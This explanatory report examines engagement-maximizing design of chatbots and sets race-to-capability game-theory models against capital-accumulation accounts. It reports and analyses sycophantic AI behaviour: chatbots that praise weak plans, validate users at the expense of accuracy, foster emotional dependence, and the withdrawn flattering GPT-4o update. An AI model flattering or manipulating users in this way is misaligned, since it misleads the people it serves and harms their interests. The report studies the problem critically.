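# Engagement-maximizing design of AI products as a commercially driven race behavior

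## Engagement, retention and sycophancy in AI products

Engagement-maximizing design means designing a product to get people to use it more often, for longer or more intensively, whether or not the extra use benefits them. Critics of social media have complained about it for years and now make the same complaint about chatbots, programs that converse using a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next).

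An AI company can win users from a rival by building a more capable model, such as one that finds spreadsheet errors the rival's model misses. It can also make its product more pleasant to return to without improving the model's abilities. For example, its chatbot might remember the user's dog, call a mediocre business plan brilliant, and end each answer with an offer to continue. Engagement tuning means changing a model or its interface to raise use, apart from any gain in capability. People usually describe competition between AI developers as a race to build the most capable system. If companies also compete through engagement tuning, that might be a sign that the need to turn investors' money into growing revenue drives the race. How strong a sign it is depends on what the companies did and why, and both are hard to discuss without precise terms.

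### Measuring use

Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product, whether or not the use benefits them. Engineers measure it by counting user actions. *PrefRec* (2022), a paper on recommender systems (software that picks the next video or article in a feed), uses the number of items a user consumes per visit and how often the user visits. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents are messages per conversation and conversations per week.

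Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated period. Suppose 1,000 people first use a chatbot on 1 March. If 400 of them use it on 2 March, one-day retention is 40%. If 150 use it on 31 March, thirty-day retention is 15%. Suppose a friendlier version raises thirty-day retention to 18%. If the product gains a million new users a month, 30,000 more people from each month's intake will use it thirty days after their first visit, even if the model has not become better at anything.

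Daily active users are the distinct people who use a product on a given day, so someone who opens the app twenty times counts once. The number can rise while retention falls if advertising or news coverage brings in new users faster than existing ones leave.

OpenAI began using these measures fairly late. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, and that some staff asked why it should matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. In October 2025, a memo to all employees set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

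### How a company changes a chatbot and picks a version

Developers start from a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes this model to imitate example responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards the kinds of responses that score well.

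The scores come from several reward signals. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, and the weights can lead a model to flatter users even if nobody decided that it should. In an example with invented numbers, a user shares a weak business plan. A candid response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a gushing one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the candid response wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the gushing response wins by 0.74 to 0.60.

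Once a company has a candidate version it likes, it usually runs an A/B test, giving different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they do. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them must come from the versions. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

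An A/B test is good at finding out which version scores higher on the chosen measure, but as Kohavi (2016) said in a talk on experiments at Microsoft, it tells you "which variant won, not why". Kohavi (2012) recounts an incident at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Two of Bing's main measures, queries per user and revenue per user, rose in that group by more than 10% and more than 30% respectively, presumably because people who could not find an answer searched again and clicked on more advertisements.

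According to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing's remedy is to weigh revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, which indicates whether people are coming back or giving up. Those measures would have caught a search engine that annoys people, but they might not catch a chatbot that pleases them too much. OpenAI's A/B tests did not detect the flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days.

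### Five things that overlap

Usefulness, engagement, sycophancy, emotional dependence and deceptive design occur together in some AI products, but any of them can occur without the others. People often treat all five as one phenomenon when they argue about chatbots.

Usefulness is how much a product helps a person achieve their own considered aims. If someone opens a language tutor every day because their Spanish is improving, its high engagement reflects its usefulness. A tax assistant that sorts out a return in ten minutes once a year may be more useful, but its engagement will be very low.

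Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, so praise for a good proof doesn't count. OpenAI also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Sycophancy does not necessarily raise engagement. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users and found many who thought the praise at the top of each answer was a waste of time. Others described a pull like addiction, and some who were dealing with trauma or isolation sought affirmation and said it helped them. These last cases are hard to classify, because affirmation that served users' interests without misleading them would fall outside the definition.

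The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a user's emotional dependence as intense need and craving, together with an unhealthy pattern of submission and habits such as self-deception. A programmer who spends eight hours a day with a coding assistant is a heavy user but probably not a dependent one. The same report cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, though attachment is a looser notion than dependence.

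Outsiders will struggle to tell dependence on AI from coping where the two overlap. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One could not afford the $200 that therapy cost, and another wanted a person to talk to but had none. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This is what one would expect if some of the adolescents were using AI to cope.

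Deceptive interface design works through the product around the model, for example by making the cancel button hard to find or counting down to a deadline that does not exist. The closing offer in many ChatGPT answers ("Would you like me to...") is a borderline case. Some users in a study by Noshin and colleagues thought it was meant to keep them talking, but it hides nothing and sometimes proposes the next step the user wanted. Design can also make a platform addictive without deceiving its users. Brookings (2026) reports that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

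All five can occur in any chatbot, but the mix differs by product. A companion app's main service is a simulated friend, partner or character, and attachment is a large part of what it sells. Replika, which lets people create an AI friend, is an early example. ChatGPT is a general assistant. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT is not designed to mimic relationships, although people may use it that way.

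### What a return visit shows

Companies cannot directly observe whether users benefit from a product, so they infer it from behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this inference can fail even when a company only wants its users to be happy. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps, and the host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. Refilling would have been fine if the bowl had held salad, but the guest was hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

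Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", whose view of the matter counts as the user's real interest. After each item in a feed, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$. Each item also has a probability $p$ of hooking system 1, in which case the user takes the next item without deciding anything. An item is worth $v$ on average until system 2 has had enough and nothing afterwards, and every item costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. From these assumptions the average session length $L$ and the user's net benefit $B$ follow:

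$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad B = \frac{v}{1-q} - W L$$

With $q = 0.9$, $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and no hooks ($p = 0$), the average session lasts 10 items and the user comes out 5 ahead. At $p = 0.8$, the session lasts 14 items and the user is only 1 ahead. At $p = 0.9$, it would last 19 items and leave the user 4 behind, and since system 2 can foresee this, the user quits altogether. The company would see sessions lengthen by 40% just before it lost the user. But sessions could also have grown from 10 items to 14 because the content improved and system 2 wanted more of it, in which case the user's benefit would have risen from 5 to 7. The company cannot tell from session length alone which of these happened. The model describes feeds, and its application to chatbots is an analogy, but a conversation that continues because each answer prompts another message has much the same structure.

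Return visits look like a better measure, since coming back tomorrow takes more of a decision than scrolling on. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, develop this idea. In their model every visit raises the rate of later visits through two channels:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( \alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

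Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of visits at time $t$, $\mu$ is the background rate, and the sum runs over past visits at times $t'$. The $\alpha_1$ term is the effect of impulse and the $\alpha_2$ term is the effect of real usefulness. Both depend on what the user saw at each visit. The key assumption is that $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, so the effect of impulse fades faster. If this holds, the timing of return visits shows how much each contributed, and the method recovers the difference on synthetic data.

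The model's conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. Agarwal and colleagues grant that impulse can bring people back too, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. That is a serious omission for social media. In a randomized experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, a sign of habit. Participants who could limit their own future screen time cut their use substantially, which suggests that they had been using social media more than they wanted to. The policy brief *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* attributes about one-third of social media use to addiction.

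The evidence on chatbots is thinner. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the version of the chatbot that participants received made no significant difference to their outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use rather than resulted from it.

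### "Healthy engagement" and its critics

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks how many people return within a day, a week or a month, and treats their return as proof that the product is useful. It argues that its interests match those of its users because people who get real help will subscribe for the long term. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI adds that it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

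Critics interpret the same return visits differently. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that the company had foreseen some of the harm. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that the financial motive to maximize engagement, which grows stronger with advertising, may lead chatbots to manipulate users emotionally. Vecchione and colleagues interpret continued use as a constrained choice. Their participants valued the immediate, nonjudgmental support but worried about dependency, and they stayed because the alternatives cost too much. One interviewee in *Generative Confidants* (2026) said that maximum use of a technology often conflicts with a person's well-being.

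OpenAI's inference is weaker because it relies on a measure that habit and scarcity can also raise. Its statements are evidence of its stated goals, and "non-beneficial" means little in practice without a test of benefit separate from use. The critics' case is also incomplete, because an incentive to manipulate does not establish that anyone acted on it. A sample of 18 people whom researchers recruited because they already relied on chatbots for support cannot show how common the problem is.

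### Two explanations

This report draws on separate literatures to reconstruct two explanations for why companies tune AI products for engagement. In a capability race, developers gain by having more capable AI than their rivals and may give up safety for speed. Engagement tuning is then either a by-product of hurried training and testing or a way to raise money and collect data for the next model.

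On the capital-accumulation account, companies must make a profit and reinvest it, or be displaced by competitors that do. Tuning products for engagement is then an ordinary part of keeping customers whose use brings in revenue, and companies would do it even where it didn't make their AI more capable.

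## What models of a race to capability predict

Economists and AI researchers have modeled the capability race as a game, which specifies the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. To predict what companies in such a race would do, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own. Depending on the numbers assumed, the companies in these models skimp on safety, race at full speed or hold back together, but none would spend money to make a chatbot more flattering.

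### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

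A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning rather than losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the probability of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

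$$s = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{if } \mu < en, \qquad s = 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\mu = 1.5$ and enmity $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, each chooses 0.3, and the chance rises to 70%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose total safety. A larger $\mu$ also makes everyone safer, because differences in capability then decide most races and a team gains less by cutting safety.

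In the two-team example, disaster becomes more likely when the teams know more. The formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and about 52% if each knows both. When each team knows both, the stronger team always wins, but its safety level is its lead divided by $e$, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

### A market along the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over $W$ rounds and lets developers earn money along the way, whereas a team in the preceding model earns nothing until somebody finishes. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs $c$ and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at speed $s > 1$ (here $s$ is speed, not safety). Whoever finishes first takes a prize $B$, and products sold during the race bring in a smaller benefit $b$ per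 round.

A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability $p_r$, and one that mixes the two moves faces a proportionally smaller risk. In any round where a developer plays UNSAFE, others find out with probability $p_{fo}$, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) divide the market, worth $b$ per round, between two developers in proportion to their speed. With $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$ and no detection, two SAFE developers earn 1 each per round, which is half the market less the cost of safety. If one switches to UNSAFE, it earns 2.4 and its rival 0.6. If both switch, they earn 2 each. If the risk of a setback is ignored, UNSAFE earns more in every round, whatever the rival does.

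Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than assuming that developers work out an equilibrium. One strategy always plays SAFE, another always plays UNSAFE, and a conditional strategy starts with SAFE and then repeats the rival's last move.

When the prize per round, $B/W$, is much larger than $b$, the market hardly matters. Two safe developers then average $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and average $sB/2W$, but they keep it only with probability $1 - p_r$. So both are better off safe when

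$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Copying favours safety only under a stricter condition, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. Averaged over one safe and one unsafe opponent, SAFE does better when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1 - p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk lies between them, everyone would be better off if all developers chose safety, but the population drifts to UNSAFE. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue for regulation there. They argue against regulation below 0.33 because the benefit of speed outweighs the risk for developers.

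In a long race $b$ outweighs the prize, and the model begins to resemble an ordinary product market. Suppose others catch unsafe developers half the time. A safe developer facing an unsafe one now earns 1.8 per round, because it sells to the whole market whenever its rival is caught. The rival earns 1.2 before any setback, so safe developers take over. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) also concludes that rewards along the way matter. In its contest, every team pays for its research whether or not it wins, and the possibility of an intermediate prize helps determine the quality of the resulting AI.

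People who play Han's game behave roughly as the dilemma zone suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory version of the race, participants chose Unsafe often in every treatment, even when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90%. Players who had fallen behind chose it more than players who were ahead. This is some evidence that a lagging company will cut corners, though a student choosing between two buttons is in a very different position from a company with a board and a legal department. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same kind of race, and they state that the game does not fully model a real AI company. In their version the prize is 100 and a race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always chose Unsafe would earn only 18 each from the market,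 and most of the money is in the prize.

### Profit-maximizing firms and a shared disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model to study when AI companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down.

There are two firms, and at every moment each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability, $A_i$, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and it becomes no less likely as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm $i$ earns profit at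 the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0,$$

where $A_j$ is the rival's capability. Let $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and start both firms at zero, so each earns 1. If one firm gains 0.1 in capability, its profit rises to 1.22 and its rival's falls to 0.90. If both gain 0.1, both earn 1.11. Progress by one firm takes profit from the other, but progress by both makes both richer.

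The firms have to weigh this growth against the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety threshold would be as valuable as it is under the actual risk.

Profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$ if both firms race, and at $g(\alpha - \beta)$ if both pace themselves to the threshold. Pacing together therefore lowers their growth rate by $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$. When the effective hazard is below this difference, either firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not.

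A firm that slows down alone loses more profit growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival pulls ahead. When the effective hazard is above this higher figure, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. Between the two figures, both are equilibria. With $g = 0.5$, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if the other will race regardless.

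Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide new capability for a time $L$ before release, it can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts, so Fudenberg and Koh see a use for outside evaluators who track what firms have built internally.

### Dividing up a company's resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rivalry between countries, a government chooses between pausing completely and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe.

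The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) is unusual in including customers. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning it by about 1.08. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

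In Gan's main scenario, three labs race through the last stretch of development in 18 months. Under a common rule on research spending, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it would take 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize before removing the shared hazard eliminates over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, removing the contest eliminates 65% of the gap, or 44% in a scenario with a lower starting risk.

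Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value produces that share. Impatience and the shared hazard account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed to reach it, and the calibration attributes the rest to the contest. The result is therefore not evidence that competition for the prize drives real labs. If real labs also do research because investors expect revenue to grow, a calibration like this would count that pressure as part of the contest. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate.

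### Why no company in these models tunes for engagement

Now give a company in any of these games one more option. For a small fee it can tune its chatbot for engagement.

Paying to tune a product for engagement is a mistake in all three models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and tuning changes neither term. In Han's race, speed determines how developers split the market. If tuning costs 0.2 per round, a safe developer facing another safe one earns 0.8 instead of 1, and its payoff against an unsafe one also falls by 0.2. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit depends only on the two firms' capabilities, $A_i$ and $A_j$. This remains true when they replace the exponential with a much more general profit function, $\pi_i(A_i, A_j)$.

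Gan explicitly leaves customer services out of the labs' payoff to isolate the incentive to develop faster. Under the common rule, research falls to 0.06% of computing power and safety stays at 5%. The remaining 95% or so goes to serving customers, which adds nothing to the labs' payoff in the model. A separate paper by Gan examines how computing power is divided between customers and research.

Race models do include money. Armstrong and colleagues describe the winner's project as "successful and profitable". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends their model to study a pledge to give away enormous profits, and says that the prize could be profit, market share or economic power. But in these models a company can earn more only by having more capable AI or developing it sooner, not by making its AI nicer to talk to.

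These models also leave out how revenue could feed back into capability. If a company tunes its chatbot for engagement to pay for its next model, engagement helps it compete on capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance determines capability, and in Han's, developers can't spend their earnings on going faster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing to develop, so extra money wouldn't help them. In Gan's model, computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model comes closest, because more resources per firm always bring forward the technology's expected arrival. Tuning for engagement would speed up that race if it raised those resources, but the model doesn't include that link.

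Engagement tuning needs its own variable because it can raise revenue without advancing the capability frontier. It can't be folded into $A_i$ by letting $A_i$ mean the overall appeal of a company's product, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model $A_i$ also determines the risk of disaster. If flattery counted as capability, a chatbot that complimented its users more would raise the risk of a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team could build transformative AI first by making its product more flattering.

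Race models can help explain flattery that nobody chose. A company in a hurry might skip a test that would have caught it, much as a developer in Han's game plays UNSAFE to save time. If that is the cause, the company should have no reason to keep the flattery once someone points it out, unless fixing it would slow the company down. If a company notices the flattery and keeps it because users are returning more often, these models can't explain that decision.

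These models address when competition leads developers to take catastrophic risks, and for that purpose they don't need a variable for how a chatbot ends a conversation. Bova and colleagues point out that players in real races also advertise, lobby and collaborate, and that other papers model some of these choices. Omitting product design matters only if someone treats the race to capability as a complete explanation of what AI companies do.

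### Putting engagement into the payoffs

Companies do tune for engagement in some very simple games. The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Two firms, A and B, have equally capable chatbots and split 100 units of revenue. If neither or both tune for engagement, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. Tuning also costs a firm 5 in expected liability from lawsuits and fines, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 50. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

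| | Firm B does not tune | Firm B tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A does not tune** | 50, 50 | 40, 55 |
| **Firm A tunes** | 55, 40 | 45, 45 |

A does better by tuning its chatbot whether B leaves its own alone (55 against 50) or tunes it too (45 against 40). The same is true for B, so both tune and end up with 45 each, although each would have had 50 if neither had tuned. Neither has become more capable, and 10 units of revenue have gone to the liability.

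Let the expected liability be $L$. Tuning adds 10 units to a firm's revenue whatever its rival does, raising it either from 50 to 60 or from 40 to 50. So a firm tunes when $L$ is below 10, refrains when $L$ is above 10, and is indifferent at exactly 10. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a middle range in which each firm waits to see what the other does, but this one does not.

The threshold of 10 applies to a market of 100. If the market doubles and tuning still shifts a tenth of it, a firm can gain 20, so a liability of 15 would no longer be enough to deter it.

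Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. People often describe the race to build superintelligence as one too, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that description and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom. The example doesn't settle that dispute, because its dilemma comes entirely from the revenue shares and would exist even if the risk of catastrophe were zero.

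If the firms choose only once, an agreement not to tune fails, because a firm that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own. If they face the same choice every quarter, each can threaten to tune forever once the other does. A firm that breaks the agreement then earns 55 for one quarter and 45 in every later quarter, instead of a steady 50. The agreement holds if each firm values the next quarter's revenue at least half as much as this quarter's, which is an easy condition to meet.

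But each firm also has to be able to see whether the other is tuning, and that condition is harder to meet. Although a firm can see how fast a rival's chatbot answers or how well it does on a benchmark, it can't see how much weight the rival gave to user approval in training. Friendlier answers don't settle the question, since they might have come from an honest attempt to be helpful. As in Fudenberg and Koh's point about hidden progress, a firm gains more by cheating the longer it can cheat unnoticed.

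The example also assumes that tuning only moves users from one firm to the other. Suppose instead that when both firms tune, people spend more time with chatbots overall and total revenue rises to 120. Each firm then gets 60, less 5 for liability, which leaves it with 55 rather than the 50 it would get if neither tuned. Whenever total revenue rises above 110, the firms no longer face a dilemma and would have no reason to welcome a rule against tuning. Any harm falls on users, whose interests don't appear in the payoffs.

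This difference could show up in how real companies respond to regulation. Companies competing for a fixed number of users should welcome a rule that binds all of them, but they should resist it if tuning enlarges the whole market. Even a monopolist, with nobody to race against, would tune if the extra revenue exceeded the liability.

### A rescue or a concession?

A defender of race models could take the example as good news. It has the familiar shape, in which each company does something it would rather nobody did, for fear of losing ground to a rival. All it took was an extra term in the payoffs, and economists add terms to models all the time. The same repair works on Fudenberg and Koh's profit function. Let $T_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ tunes and 0 if it doesn't:

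$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j + \gamma T_i - \delta T_j}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much tuning helps the firm, and $\delta$ measures how much the rival's tuning hurts it. If tuning costs a fraction $\ell$ of profit, the firm tunes whenever $e^{\gamma}(1 - \ell) > 1$. The original model sets $\gamma = \delta = 0$, so no firm will give up any profit to tune. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a firm will give up as much as 9.5% of its profit.

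After this repair, the condition for tuning includes neither the firms' speeds nor the risk of disaster, which is awkward for the defender. Two firms that had agreed to pace their research would tune exactly as much as two firms racing at full speed, so in this version of the model, slowing the race would not change how companies treat their users. This result follows partly from multiplying the effects together, and a model in which revenue paid for research would connect tuning to research speed.

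The two-firm example has the same problem. The firms' chatbots are equally capable at the start and at the end. Two cereal makers deciding whether to add more sugar could face the same payoffs. If this counts as an AI race, "race" means any rivalry between companies, and saying that a race caused the tuning means only that the companies had competitors. The 10 units of revenue explain the behaviour, and critics of pure capability models say those models leave out this kind of revenue.

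The critics are right that a race model can describe competition for engagement as a coordination failure only after someone has put commercial payoffs into it. Defenders can fairly answer that they need to concede nothing more. The example assumes that firms prefer more profit to less, as economists of every school do, and takes the 100 units of revenue as given. It doesn't explain why a company that could operate comfortably on 40 units would compete for 50. One proposed explanation, from accounts based on capital accumulation, is that a company that passes up the extra revenue won't be able to keep operating comfortably for long.

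## What accounts based on capital accumulation predict

Accounts based on capital accumulation try to explain why a company that has taken investors' money can't pass up extra revenue, even if the people running it want to. The best-known version comes from Karl Marx, who began with the path money takes through a business.

### Money that has to come back larger

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, contrasts two uses of money. A peasant who sells corn and buys clothes turns a commodity into money and the money into another commodity (C—M—C), and stops once he has the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 begins and ends with money:

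$$M - C - M', \qquad M' = M + \Delta M$$

Here $M$ is the £100 and $\Delta M$ is the extra £10. The £10 is the merchant's only reason to trade, since the merchant already had the £100.

The merchant has advanced the £100 and expects it back, so the operation fails if nobody buys the cotton. The peasant needs only so many clothes, but a merchant who has turned £100 into £110 has the same reason to turn the £110 into more. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits.

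Most companies buy inputs, make something with them, and sell the result. *Capital Volume II* therefore puts production ($P$) in the middle of the circuit, M—C...P...C′—M′. Marx believed that the extra value came from workers' unpaid labour. Most economists now reject that theory, but the argument about chatbots doesn't depend on it.

Suppose a company raises $100 million, spends it on engineers and computers to train a model, and sells subscriptions to a chatbot for $20 a month. Until people subscribe, all the investors have for their money is a trained model. If each subscriber costs $9 a month to serve, the company keeps $11, so it has to sell 10 million months of subscription to turn the $100 million into $110 million. When a share $r$ of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber stays for $1/(1-r)$ months. At 80% retention that is 5 months, so the company needs 2 million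 people to sign up. At 90% it is 10 months, so the company needs only 1 million. These figures are the same whether subscribers stay because the model has improved or because it flatters them.

A business owner could in principle spend each year's gain and start again with the original sum, which Marx calls simple reproduction. Competition makes this hard to keep up, because staying in an industry takes more and more capital as the industry develops. According to Marx, an owner therefore has to keep enlarging his capital just to preserve it, and feels this pressure from his competitors as "external coercive laws".

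For example, two chatbot companies each start with $100 million and earn 20% a year. One pays out its profits and the other reinvests them. After five years the first still has $100 million and the second has $249 million. If training a competitive model costs $100 million at the start and 20% more each year, the first company can't afford the second year's model even though it has never made a loss.

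The capital accumulation account doesn't require anyone to be greedy. Marx thought a miser's passion for wealth was a personal quirk, but a capitalist's was the effect of a social mechanism. An AI executive's sincere concern for users is therefore not evidence against the account, which predicts that competition will override that concern.

Marx's earlier *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* comes closer to describing engagement tuning itself. Marx writes there that under private property everyone speculates on creating a new need in someone else, to make that person dependent in a new way. A chatbot that people feel unable to do without would fit this description. But the passage reads as an accusation and gives no way to predict which companies will do this or when. The circuit of capital is better for predicting this because it connects a company's conduct to where its money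 comes from.

### The argument in four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction that joins Marx's circuit to the claims of recent critics. No single author puts it in this form.

1. Investors put money into an AI company to get back more than they put in.
2. A company that sells a chatbot to consumers can return that money only if enough users stay.
3. The company can make users like the chatbot more, and return to it more out of habit, without making it more capable.
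4. If a company declines to do this, rivals that do it will take its users or its investors.

Therefore, companies that sell chatbots to consumers will tune them for engagement.

The conclusion follows only with the added assumption that tuning for engagement is profitable, and more profitable than other uses of the same money. Tuning might cost more than it brings in, for example through lawsuits or users who find flattery irritating.

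The premise that investors want a return is the safest of the four, but they may be willing to wait a long time for it. Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, describes how Google at first used search records only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash of 2001, its investors grew impatient, and it began to use the records to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. If AI companies follow the same path, they will probably tune their products harder for engagement when outside money becomes scarce, and a company with patient backers could put this off for years.

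How much a company earns from keeping users engaged depends on who pays. A subscriber who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day pays the same $20 as one who asks it a question a week, and costs more to serve. A company funded by flat subscriptions therefore has a reason to encourage renewals, but a reason to encourage long conversations only if they lead to renewals. Advertising revenue depends more directly on time spent.

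Some developers say openly that engagement is their goal. Luong, who runs the small companion app OpenCharacter, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the impetus was to "just maximise engagement". The app's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

Companies try to increase use without improving the model. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features from 53 existing apps and programs over four months. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations, where users could not remove it. WhatsApp added Meta's assistant to the search bar that people used to find contacts and messages. Beignon and colleagues think that companies benefit partly because more use helps to justify a price increase. They gathered the examples from software that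 they and people they knew were using, and they did not measure whether use went up.

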